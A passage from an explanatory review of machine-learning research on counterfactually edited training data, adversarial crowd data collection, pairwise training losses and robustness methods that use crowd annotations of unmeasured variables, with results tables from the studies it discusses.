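However, these test sets did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) balanced them and repeated the comparison in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Combined data still did better, but several of the gains were much smaller. For naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, the gain fell from 15.7 points to 4.3 on Amazon and from 12.1 to 4.0 on Yelp. BERT's gain fell from 5.1 points to 3.3 on Amazon but rose from 3.6 to 10.2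 on Twitter.

### Sentence pairs with a rewritten premise

Rewriting premises counters the artifacts that let a classifier guess the label from the hypothesis. The original pair and its two premise edits share the same hypothesis, so that hypothesis appears with all three labels. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis is therefore trained on contradictory labels for the same input.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a recurrent network on hypotheses alone. It scored 60.2% on the ordinary SNLI test set when trained on 8,300 original examples, 44.0% when trained on the same number of examples from the combined set, and 32.4% when trained on only edited examples. The last score is slightly below the 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

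BERT, which saw both sentences, became better at using the premise:

| BERT's training data | Original pairs | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

The edits raised accuracy on rewritten premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary pairs by about 4. Models trained on the full SNLI training set, 60 times larger, did worse on the rewritten premises than models trained on the small set with edits.

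### Noise in the core feature

The 2019 paper contained no mathematical model of why this works. Kaushik and colleagues proposed one in 2020, using linear regression with one core feature x₁ and one spurious feature x₂. A confounder z affects both. In the causal version of the model, the text determines the label y, as when an annotator reads a review and decides that it is positive:

- x₁ = bz + noise
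- x₂ = cz + noise
- y = ax₁ + noise

If the regression has exact values of x₁ and x₂, it gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight 0. The spurious feature x₂ is correlated with the label but adds no information once x₁ is available.

This changes if the regression has only a noisy measurement of x₁. As an example, let a, b, c and the variances of z and of the three noise terms all be 1, and let s be the variance of the measurement noise. The weights are then 3/(3 + 2s) on the core feature and s/(3 + 2s) on the spurious one:

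| Measurement noise, s | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Very large | close to 0 | close to 0.50 |

The spurious feature is now useful because it provides information about z, which provides information about the true value of x₁. The words of a review contain no measurement error, but a network trained on a limited number of reviews learns an imperfect representation of the opinion in them, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has an effect similar to measurement error.

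Noise in the spurious feature has the opposite effect. If s is 1 and x₂ also has measurement noise of variance 4, the weights are 0.65 on the core feature and 0.06 on the spurious one.

An editor changes x₁ directly, so z no longer determines it. The spurious feature, x₂, still depends on z, but z no longer affects the label. x₂ and y are therefore no longer correlated, and the regression gives x₂ no weight, however noisy the measurement of x₁ is. In the example with s = 1, the weights become 0.67 and 0 if x₁ varies as much after editing as before. Real editing only approximates an experiment in which x₁ is set at random, because the dataset supplies one value and the worker writes another to fit the opposite label.

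### When the label causes the text

The anticausal version reverses the arrow between the core feature and the label. A reviewer already has an opinion y, which influences the words x₁. Another hidden property q, such as the film's genre, influences other words x₂. The confounder z affects both y and q. For instance, a film's audience could affect both its genre and its ratings, since fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more generously than horror fans do.

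A regression that predicts y here uses the spurious feature even without measurement error, because words are an imperfect sign of an opinion and knowing the genre helps. If all the constants and variances are 1, the weights are 0.625 on x₁ and 0.125 on x₂. With measurement noise of variance 1 on x₁, the weights become 0.45 and 0.18.

In this version, the editor imagines the review that the same person would have written if they had held the opposite opinion. This amounts to changing y and leaving q as it was. It cuts the path from z to y, so the genre no longer predicts the opinion.

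Both versions justify the same edits, but the choice between them matters when there are no edited examples. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a classifier counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing only that feature would not change its predictions. Ordinary data cannot confirm this, because it doesn't show how each text would read with only that feature changed, but it can reveal some violations. In the causal version with a confounder, an invariant classifier must have the same distribution of predictions for every value of the spurious feature. In the anticausal version, the distributions must match only among examples with the same label.

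Suppose 60% of romance reviews and 40% of horror reviews are positive. In the anticausal version, a classifier may call fewer horror reviews positive, as long as it treats positive reviews the same way in both genres, and negative reviews the same way in both. Requiring it to label the same share of reviews positive in each genre would force it to make mistakes. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition can discard useful information or fail to produce an invariant classifier.

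Another option is to rewrite the spurious feature and keep the label, for example by turning a horror review into a romance review with the same opinion. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) proves that, in the anticausal case, if every example has an accurate version for each value of the spurious feature, a classifier's expected error on the enlarged dataset equals its error on data without the confounding. But accuracy is hard to define for some features. Feder and colleagues give the example of adapting an American text for another country, where the editor must decide how much of the content to change along with the language. If annotators make such decisions by intuition, it is unclear what the edited data guarantees.

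### Testing the explanation with random words

If the words that people edit in real text correspond to x₁ in the regression model, replacing them with random words should make a classifier rely more on spurious features and therefore do worse in other domains. Replacing the other words should hurt its performance in those domains less, or even improve it.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing 10% to 100% of the chosen words in the training reviews and leaving the test sets unchanged. They trained each classifier five times and averaged the results. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they replaced all the edited words or all the other words.

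| Classifier | Words replaced | Film reviews | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Edited | −11.1 | −28.7 |
| Linear | All others | −9.8 | +1.5 |
| Recurrent network | Edited | −17.7 | −24.8 |
| Recurrent network | All others | −9.8 | +4.2 |
| BERT | Edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The linear classifier lost about as much accuracy on film reviews when the researchers replaced the edited words as when they replaced the unedited ones, but on Yelp it lost accuracy only when they replaced the edited words. This fits the prediction well. BERT's results fit less well, because BERT lost accuracy on Yelp in both cases. However, it gained 1.4 to 1.7 points there when the researchers replaced only 10–30% of the unedited words, so small amounts of noise may have helped and larger amounts removed too much of the text.

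Highlighted phrases gave broadly similar results. The researchers trained Longformer, a relative of BERT for long documents, on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues collected in 2007. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 26.4 points with noise in the highlighted phrases. With noise everywhere else, it fell from 88.6% to 84.7%, although the paper's discussion describes this as a gain. Highlighting takes less work than rewriting, but developers can add edited copies to any training set without changing the loss.

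The result was different when an algorithm chose the words. When Kaushik and colleagues used a network's attention to select the evidence, noise in the selected words lowered the linear classifier's score on Yelp by 4.0 points, and noise in the other words lowered it by 5.5. The people who edited the reviews had evidently found words that mattered more for judging text from another source.

The researchers ran a similar test with BERT on inference pairs. Noise in the marked words lowered accuracy by about 20 points on the original kind of data and by 21.3 to 31.5 points on four other test sets. Noise in the unmarked words lowered it by 6.2 points on the original kind of data and by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the other four sets. But the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and many of these pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, so part of the difference may come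 from the amount of text they replaced.

Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and acknowledge that real text differs from a model with separate features. They also point out that a spurious correlation can still hold in some new domains. For example, a link between genre and opinion in book reviews may hold for audiobooks but not for kitchen appliances, so a classifier that stops using genre might do no better on audiobooks.

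### Comparison with automatic style transfer

Paying people to rewrite text makes sense only if software can't do it as well. Kaushik and colleagues tested four style-transfer systems, published between 2017 and 2020, that try to change a text's sentiment while preserving its content. The systems worked best on short passages, so the researchers converted each review sentence by sentence and joined the results. They then trained classifiers on the original and converted reviews together. The table shows BERT's accuracy on the balanced test sets, with about 3,400 training examples in every row.

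| Training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80.0% | 72.6% | 84.3% |
| Originals and style transfer, worst system | 61.8% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| Originals and style transfer, best system | 78.4% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| Originals and human edits | 83.3% | 82.8% | 86.6% |

Human edits did better than every style-transfer system on every test set, with BERT and with the three other classifiers. Adding reviews converted by style transfer did better than adding the same number of originals in only 8 of 48 comparisons and worse in the other 40, although the researchers write that style transfer often improved on training with originals alone.

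The converted reviews were probably poor examples of the opposite opinion. BERT trained only on converted reviews classified between 37.9% and 70.6% of the original reviews correctly, depending on the conversion system. When trained only on human revisions, it classified 80.4% correctly. Converting reviews one sentence at a time may have contributed to this, since a plot summary often contains sentences with no opinion to reverse.

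This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because current language models write far more fluently than those systems. *CoBA* (2025) describes a general move from human-written to generated counterfactuals. Researchers still use the human edits as an out-of-distribution test, and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) extends the English inference edits to other languages for this purpose.

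## When rewritten examples do not help

Edited reviews made classifiers more accurate on reviews from other sources, but edited inference data was less successful. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three datasets:

- the 1,700 SNLI pairs in the 2019 training set that workers had gone on to edit
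- those pairs and their edits, 8,300 examples in all
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, for which they drew five different random samples

They trained 20 models on each dataset and tested them on MultiNLI, which covers ten kinds of text, whereas SNLI's premises all describe scenes. Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on an equally large set of ordinary pairs. The edits seem to have helped only because they added data.

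*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) and *PairCFR* later made the same comparison. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI. The *PairCFR* figures are for the half of the validation set whose genres also appear in MultiNLI's training set.

| Study | Model | Ordinary pairs | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and He | BERT | 59.7% | 60.2% |
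| Joshi and He | RoBERTa | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| *PairCFR* | BERT | 57.4% | 58.5% |
| *PairCFR* | RoBERTa | 70.4% | 70.4% |

An edited copy repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new example does. Huang and colleagues counted 60,200 different four-word sequences in the ordinary set, 42,500 in the edited set and 21,500 in the originals alone.

In one test, models trained on the edited set did worse than models trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than models trained on the 1,700 originals. The test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation word without changing the correct label.

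### What an edit costs

If an edit costs much less than a new example, comparing equal numbers of examples understates the value of editing. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, compared equal budgets instead. They used BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages, and asked crowd workers to flip the answer to a question by adding or removing at most four words.

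Suppose a new question costs 1 unit, an edit costs r, and each new question comes with three edits. A budget of b then pays for b / (1 + 3r) such sets of four. With a budget of 1,500, this gives:

- 3,000 questions if an edit costs a third as much as a new question
- about 2,140 if it costs 0.6 times as much
- 1,500 if it costs the same, which is also the number without any editing

When editing a question cost a third as much as writing a new one, edited data improved RoBERTa's accuracy by about 10% on expert-edited questions and about 5% on MultiRC, a different question-answering dataset. Edited data still had an advantage when editing cost 60% as much, but at equal cost the two kinds of data did about equally well.

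Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question, but their figure of $0.60 for a new one was a guess at the typical price. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, found no saving from editing when collecting inference data. Their 19 professional annotators wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one per label. The annotators started with empty text boxes in one version of the task, and in the others they edited a copy of the premise or a similar sentence. Every version took three to four minutes per premise, so most of that time probably wasn't spent typing.

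This doesn't show what an edit costs in general. Bowman's annotators could delete the text they were given and had to write an example for each of the three labels, while the BoolQ workers only had to flip one answer. But if edits and new examples cost about the same, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to buy edits for training. Huang and colleagues still recommend edits for test sets.

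Bowman and colleagues also found that fewer artifacts did not mean better training data. A model given only the hypothesis predicted 57.9% of labels correctly when annotators had written the hypotheses from scratch, and 40.4% when they had edited copies of the premise. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on each dataset and then on eight other language tasks, its average score on those tasks was higher with the from-scratch data (72.2) than with the edited data (69.6). With no inference data, it was 67.3. They concluded that artifacts were a tolerable side effect of letting annotators write freely.

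### Core features that nobody edits

Editing breaks the link between the label and every word the editor leaves unchanged. Joshi and He point out that some of these words are core features. In their example, the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" is an entailment, and a worker turns it into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" now appears with both labels, so a model may learn to ignore it, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have contradicted the premise.

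Joshi and He explain the effect with a linear model. Let the label y be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let there be one core feature r and one spurious feature s:

- r = y + noise with variance 1
- s = y + noise with variance 1

A least-squares regression that predicts y from r and s chooses weights that satisfy

2w_r + w_s = 1 and w_r + 2w_s = 1.

The 2s are the average values of r² and s², and the 1s are the average values of rs, ry and sy. The solution is ⅓ for both weights. The regression can't distinguish between the features because they have the same relation to the label.

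Now an editor makes a copy of each example with the opposite label. The editor moves r by −2y, which centres it on the new label, and leaves s as it was. In the copies, s therefore points to the wrong label. Over originals and copies together, the averages of sy and rs are both zero, and the equations become

2w_r = 1 and 2w_s = 0.

The weights are ½ and 0, so the regression has dropped the spurious feature.

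Suppose a second core feature, r₂, has the same relation to the label as r₁, but the editor changes only r₁. Like s, r₂ keeps its value while the label flips, so its weight also falls to zero. For this example, the next table shows how often the sign of the weighted sum gives the correct label on three test sets that differ in how the spurious feature behaves.

| Training data | Weights on r₁, r₂, s | s still follows the label | s is unrelated to the label | s follows the opposite label |
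|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 96% | 88% | 72% |
| Only r₁ edited | ½, 0, 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Both core features edited | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 92% | 92% | 92% |

Incomplete edits help here only if the spurious correlation reverses. If it just disappears, the model loses more by ignoring r₂ than it gains by ignoring s.

Joshi and He also derive a threshold for when incomplete edits do worse than no edits. They assume that the core features together are as informative as the spurious ones, and that the spurious features are unrelated to the label at test time. Let a be the edited features' share of the core signal (their squared mean, when the squared means of all core features add up to 1). Joshi and He put the threshold at a = 0.767, but the proof in their appendix omits the covariance between edited and unedited core features. With that term included, the error (the mean squared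 difference from the ideal model's output) is (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)) for incomplete edits and 1/6 for no edits. The threshold is then ½, so incomplete edits still do worse than no edits when they cover a small enough share of the core signal.

### Training on one kind of edit

Real sentences don't have their core features labeled, so Joshi and He used the kind of edit as a substitute for those labels. They used rules to sort the 2019 inference edits into six kinds, such as inserting words, replacing single words and changing a negation. They then trained RoBERTa either on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of one kind or on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs, and tested it on each kind of edit separately.

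| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Quantifiers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

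Training on insertions gave 79.3% accuracy on insertions but only 55.0% on negations, 14 points lower than training on ordinary pairs. The linear model predicts this pattern, but the negation test has only 80 examples, so the difference amounts to about 11 of them. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other kinds of edit, probably because that category is broad and overlaps with them.

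The harm depends on the share of edits in the training data. When Joshi and He used 7,000 examples and only 10% were insertions, the model scored 77.3% on negations, the same as with ordinary pairs alone. They also tested the BoolQ edits that Khashabi and colleagues collected, with 683 edits among 9,427 training questions. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on all five kinds of edit tested, including quantifiers, where it rose from 61.0% to 70.8%. Training on negation edits lowered accuracy on replaced words from 65.8% to 63.2%.

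The next experiments tested out-of-distribution accuracy on MultiNLI. With the total fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose as the researchers included more kinds of edit. Edited data was better than the same amount of ordinary data below about 2,000 examples but worse above that, apparently because collecting more edits did not add variety quickly enough. For models trained on BoolQ, adding more edits even lowered the score on MultiRC. Joshi and He suspect the model overfitted to the few kinds of edit in the data.

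This may also explain why edits hurt RoBERTa's performance on MultiNLI but not BERT's. RoBERTa had more pretraining, and stronger pretrained models can learn more from core features that are rare in the training set. Ordinary SNLI data contains many such features, while the edits concentrate on a few.

### Edits that strengthen a shortcut

The words that editors add can also create new spurious correlations. Adding "not" is a quick way to turn an entailment into a contradiction, and Joshi and He found that, among hypotheses with a negation word, the share of contradictions was higher in the edited set than in the originals, where contradiction was already the most common label for such hypotheses. The edited set also had a higher share of entailments among hypotheses with more than 90% of their words in the premise.

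Models trained on the edited data relied more on negation than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On MultiNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with edited data and 63.3% with ordinary data. On the test that adds "and false is not true", accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with ordinary data. Huang and colleagues had guessed that this reliance explained their own negation result.

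Editing can weaken a spurious correlation. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, annotators who wrote hypotheses from scratch used "never" 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions. When annotators instead edited copies of the premise, the link between negation and contradiction largely disappeared. Starting all three hypotheses from the same sentence may have encouraged annotators to contradict it in other ways, but the study did not test this.

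### Training on pairs

Standard training treats an original and its edit as two unrelated examples. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, also used the difference between them. An encoder first turns each text into a vector. If xᵢ is the original, xⱼ the edit and g the gradient of the model's output at xᵢ, their extra loss is

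1 − g · (xⱼ − xᵢ) / (‖g‖ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖).

The loss is zero when the gradient points directly from the original example to the edited one. Suppose an edit turns a negative example into a positive one by moving the core feature from −1 to 1 and leaving the spurious feature unchanged. The difference between the two examples is then (2, 0), and the loss penalises any gradient along the spurious feature.

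Teney and colleagues tested this with simple models on the 2019 data:

| Test data | Originals only | Originals and edits | With the gradient loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, originals | 82.6% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Film reviews, edited | 55.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Amazon | 78.6% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Twitter | 61.0% | 63.1% | 65.4% |
| Yelp | 82.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| MultiNLI | 46.0% | 42.4% | 46.8% |

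The gradient loss improved every score. When the researchers matched the pairs at random, accuracy on every test in the table except MultiNLI fell below that of training on originals and edits without the loss. The gains on those tests therefore came from the relation between an original and its edit. On MultiNLI, the loss did little more than recover the accuracy lost by adding the edits. Most of that gain did not depend on correct pairs, since random pairs still gave 45.7%. In principle, the loss can't solve the problem of unedited core features either, since those features are also missing from the difference between the two texts.

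*PairCFR* addresses that problem with a contrastive loss, which compares the model's internal representations of different examples. For an example i and another example p with the same label, the loss is

−log [ exp(s_ip/τ) / (exp(s_ip/τ) + Σₙ exp(s_in/τ)) ],

averaged over the choices of p. Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, τ is a constant, and the sum covers every example n in the batch with a different label. The loss is small when examples with the same label have similar representations and examples with different labels do not. The researchers put each original in the same batch as its edits. Separating it from an edit requires the edited words, but the batch also contains unrelated examples with other labels, and the unedited words help to separate it from those. Training minimises a weighted average of this loss and the ordinary one.

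The table shows RoBERTa's results with equal amounts of training data. The inference average covers both halves of MultiNLI, as well as tests of negation, spelling errors and word overlap. The review average covers four datasets from other sources.

| Training | Negation test | Inference average | Review average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 52.5% | 64.7% | 87.1% |
| Ordinary data, contrastive loss | 56.9% | 65.9% | 89.3% |
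| Edits | 45.8% | 63.8% | 87.6% |
| Edits, gradient loss | 51.4% | 65.1% | 88.1% |
| Edits, contrastive loss | 55.2% | 66.8% | 89.9% |

Training on edits with a contrastive loss gave the best averages, but most of the gain over ordinary training was possible without edits. Ordinary data with a contrastive loss, which used machine-translated paraphrases as extra examples with the same label, came within a point of both averages. Edits helped BERT more. It averaged 52.4% on inference when trained on ordinary data, with or without a contrastive loss, and 55.6% when trained on edits with the contrastive loss. However, BERT did slightly worse on the negation test with edits and the contrastive loss than with ordinary data.

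Putting original examples and their edited versions in the same batch raised RoBERTa's inference average from 63.8% to 66.0% without a contrastive loss. The same change lowered the average for T5, another language model, by about a point.

The researchers also varied the number of edits per original. T5 averaged 58.6% on the inference tests with one edit and 64.5% with four, compared with 61.2% when trained on 20,000 ordinary pairs. The researchers attribute the gain to the variety of the edits, but the edited training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples. Most of the advantage over ordinary data came from the word-overlap test, where T5 scored 67.1% with the edits and 52.9% with ordinary data. On the two halves of MultiNLI, the edits were ahead by 1.5 points or less.

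### Asking for examples that a model gets wrong

If editors keep making the same changes, a developer can reward them for finding something the model hasn't learned. In adversarial data collection, annotators write examples while a trained model answers them, and try to make it fail. Nie and colleagues (2020) collected the best-known inference dataset of this kind, Adversarial NLI, in three rounds. According to *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), training on more rounds improved accuracy on adversarial examples, and mixing the adversarial data with the original data also improved accuracy on the original tests.

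Bowman and colleagues compared 8,500 examples from the combined Adversarial NLI training set with 8,500 from MultiNLI as training data to prepare a model for other tasks. RoBERTa scored slightly lower on those tasks after training on the Adversarial NLI sample (70.5 against 71.0). This is weak evidence about adversarial examples because the combined set includes all of SNLI and MultiNLI, which supply most of its examples.

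Kaushik and colleagues ran a more direct test. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to three groups, all of which wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. The first group tried to fool BERT, the second tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions, and workers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

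The researchers then built training sets of about 11,300 questions, matched by passage. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT | Any questions written against BERT | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions, written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
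| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |

Training on adversarial questions improved performance on other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, which were also written to fool a model, but hurt it on most other datasets. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones. Training only on the questions that fooled the model usually gave worse results than training on a random selection of questions from the same workers.

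The bonus seems to have changed which questions people wrote. In the validation sets, 50 of the questions that fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask about them. More of the questions that fooled BERT needed arithmetic. The workers thus targeted one model's weaknesses, which didn't necessarily make the questions cover more of the task.

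More rounds may help, because the model's weaknesses change each time developers retrain it. Wallace and colleagues (2022) ran many more rounds on a small set of passages, and found that models trained on adversarial inference data did better on a test set curated by experts than models trained on ordinary data.

As another remedy, Kaushik and colleagues suggest asking workers to edit existing questions until the model fails. Khashabi and colleagues had already done something similar with BoolQ, encouraging workers to keep changing a question until RoBERTa was unsure of the answer, though not necessarily wrong. When Joshi and He added more of these same edits, the MultiRC score fell, so using a model to guide the editors did not guarantee enough variety.

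## Asking people for causes that the dataset does not record

Annotators can highlight or rewrite only what an example contains, but they may be able to guess a variable that it leaves out. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020), Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang showed crowd workers each training example with its label and asked them to say in their own words what else might explain the label. Their training method uses the answers to estimate how the data could differ in other settings. The finished model doesn't take the answers as input, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

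### What has to stay the same

The paper's main example is a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, which is a useful sign in the general population. The model may fail in a drug rehabilitation centre, where many patients have smoked. Smokers are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease, and the dataset doesn't record smoking.

If x stands for the features, y for the label and c for the unmeasured variable, the method assumes that

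p_train(y | x, c) = p_test(y | x, c).

Suppose heart disease affects 5% of underweight non-smokers and 40% of underweight smokers everywhere. If 10% of underweight people in the general population smoke, 8.5% of underweight people there have heart disease. If 90% of the underweight patients at the centre smoke, 36.5% of them have heart disease. The relation between weight and disease differs between the two groups only because the share of smokers differs.

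Many other methods assume covariate shift, which means that p(y | x) stays the same and only the mix of features changes. That assumption fails here. Making no assumption is too pessimistic, because the worst possible test set then contains only examples that the model gets wrong. Srivastava and colleagues make an intermediate assumption, which is covariate shift over x and c together.

This works only if c includes everything that connects the change of population to the label once x is known. If patients at the centre were also older, and age affected heart disease among people of the same weight and smoking history, c would have to include age. Researchers can't confirm from the training data that c is complete.

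### A diagnosis when some patients lie

Srivastava and colleagues first tested the idea on a simulated diagnosis of pregnancy. Adolescents are more likely than adults to lie to doctors about sexual activity, so a patient's own report becomes less reliable when the patients are younger. In a simplified version with two possible labels:

- y is 1 if the patient is pregnant and −1 if she is not
- c is 1 if she tells the truth and −1 if she lies
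- x₁ = cy is her own report
- x₂ = y + noise with variance 4 is a clinical measurement

If 5% of patients lie, the average of c is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and a regression that predicts y from the report alone gives the report a weight of 0.9. If 80% lie, the average and the best weight are both 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The weight learned from the first population therefore has the wrong sign for the second.

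Adding the clinical measurement doesn't help much, because a regression trained on a population in which 5% of people lie gives little weight to such a noisy feature. The table compares this regression with a model that minimises the worst error across populations in which 0% to 80% of people lie.

| | Weight on report | Weight on measurement | Squared error, 5% lie | Squared error, 80% lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
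| Standard training | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 2.64 |
| Worst case over the share of liars | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second model ignores the report because any positive weight on it would raise the error where most patients lie, and any negative weight would raise the error where everyone tells the truth. This protection raises the error in the original population from 0.18 to 0.80. No single model is best for both populations here, though one could be if p(y | x) were the same in both.

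In the paper's own simulation, y came from a normal distribution instead of being 1 or −1, which doesn't change the averages of c. The researchers varied the share of liars in training from 5% to 80% and tested on a population where 80% lie. When they supplied values of c drawn from the correct distribution, their method relied more on the clinical measurement than standard training did and had a lower test error.

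### Why annotators need to see the label

A report of pregnancy could come from a truthful patient who is pregnant or from a lying patient who isn't. An annotator can't tell which from the report alone, but can by comparing it with the label, because the patient told the truth if the two agree.

A guess based only on x contains no information beyond x. When Srivastava and colleagues drew c without using the label, their method no longer improved robustness. This is why they don't ask for annotations at test time, when the label is unknown.

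Annotators who see the label may simply repeat it in other words, which makes the results on police data harder to interpret.

### Training for the worst subpopulation

Group DRO could protect smokers and non-smokers if annotators sorted every patient into one of these groups, but free-text answers don't come as a fixed list of groups. The researchers' objective, UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation over unmeasured variables), instead considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution. Let r(x, c) be the model's average loss on examples with features x and unmeasured variable c. Training looks for the model parameters θ that solve

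min over θ of max over Q of the average of r(x, c) in Q,

where Q is any such subpopulation, selected by x and c. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 lie, for example, a subpopulation with 80% liars can have at most about 62 members, so α must be no more than 0.0625 to cover it.

The inner maximum can be written without listing the subpopulations. It equals the smallest value, over all cutoffs η, of

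(1/α) × average of max(r(x, c) − η, 0) + η.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of patient. The average loss is 0.1 for eight of them, 1.0 for the ninth and 2.0 for the tenth. If α is 0.2, the worst subpopulation consists of the last two kinds, whose average loss is 1.5. With η = 0.5, the formula also gives 5 × (0.05 + 0.15) + 0.5 = 1.5.

r(x, c) is hard to estimate because it is an average and most combinations of x and c occur only once. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) notes that repeated observations would make this fairly easy, but that they aren't available when x describes a unique individual. If the method used each example's own loss instead, it would return to the overly pessimistic worst case and concentrate on mislabelled or unlucky examples.

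UV-DRO avoids this by assuming that similar examples have similar expected losses. Given the losses ℓᵢ of n training examples, it finds the weights hᵢ that maximise

(1/n) Σ hᵢ (ℓᵢ − η)

under three constraints:

- no weight is negative
- the average of hᵢ² is at most 1
- hᵢ − hⱼ ≤ L (‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ + ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖) for every pair of examples i and j

Training then minimises this maximum divided by α, plus η. If the smoothness assumption holds, this sum is a somewhat conservative upper bound on the worst-case loss.

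The third constraint enforces smoothness, and L controls how strict it is. If L is 1, two examples with features 0.1 apart and answers 0.2 apart can differ in weight by at most 0.3. A single mislabelled example therefore can't receive a large weight unless its neighbours do too, but a cluster of similar examples with high losses can receive large weights.

The method uses the answers only to compute the distance ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖. The researchers converted each answer to a vector with a program called Sent2Vec and measured the cosine distance between vectors, which is zero when they point in the same direction. "It was rotated" and "rotated 180 degrees" should be close together, without anyone having to define a category for rotation. The researchers collected two answers per example and averaged the distances.

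### When the answers are only approximate

Crowd workers won't usually name the true variable exactly. Srivastava and colleagues proved a bound on how far this can raise the model's worst-case loss under the true variable above the best achievable. The bound depends on two kinds of error.

The bound weakens as the distances between workers' descriptions correspond less closely to the distances between the true values. For example, two images that differ by a small rotation should get similar descriptions, and two that differ by a large rotation should get very different ones. Noise, where workers give answers that don't correspond to an example's true value, also weakens the bound. It is measured as the average distance the answers would have to move to match the true values, after translating one into the other. Its effect is divided by α, so noise matters more when the method has to protect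 a smaller subpopulation.

The answers don't have to mention the true variable, as long as some smooth translation exists between the answers and that variable. An answer about crime could stand in for a neighbourhood. But checking this would require the values of the unmeasured variable, so the bound describes when the method should work but can't be used to confirm that a particular set of answers is adequate.

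The researchers tried to reduce both kinds of error. They had each worker annotate many examples, so that the same person would tend to use the same words for the same thing. They chose Sent2Vec because its distances correlate with similarity of meaning, and they averaged two answers to reduce noise.

### Rotated digits

The first crowd experiment trained a simple logistic regression on handwritten digits from MNIST. Of the 4,000 training images, 10% were upside down and another 10% were partly covered. Every test image was upside down, and an upside-down 6 can look like a 9 if the rotation is unknown.

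Workers saw each image with its correct label and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without being told which transformations were possible. The distances between their answers closely matched those between the true transformations, except for the digit 8, which looks the same upside down.

| Training method | Accuracy on upside-down digits |
|---|---|
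| Standard training | 43% |
| Two other worst-case methods, without answers | 41–43% |
| UV-DRO, shuffled answers | 42% |
| UV-DRO, crowd answers | 48% |
| UV-DRO, true transformations | 52% |

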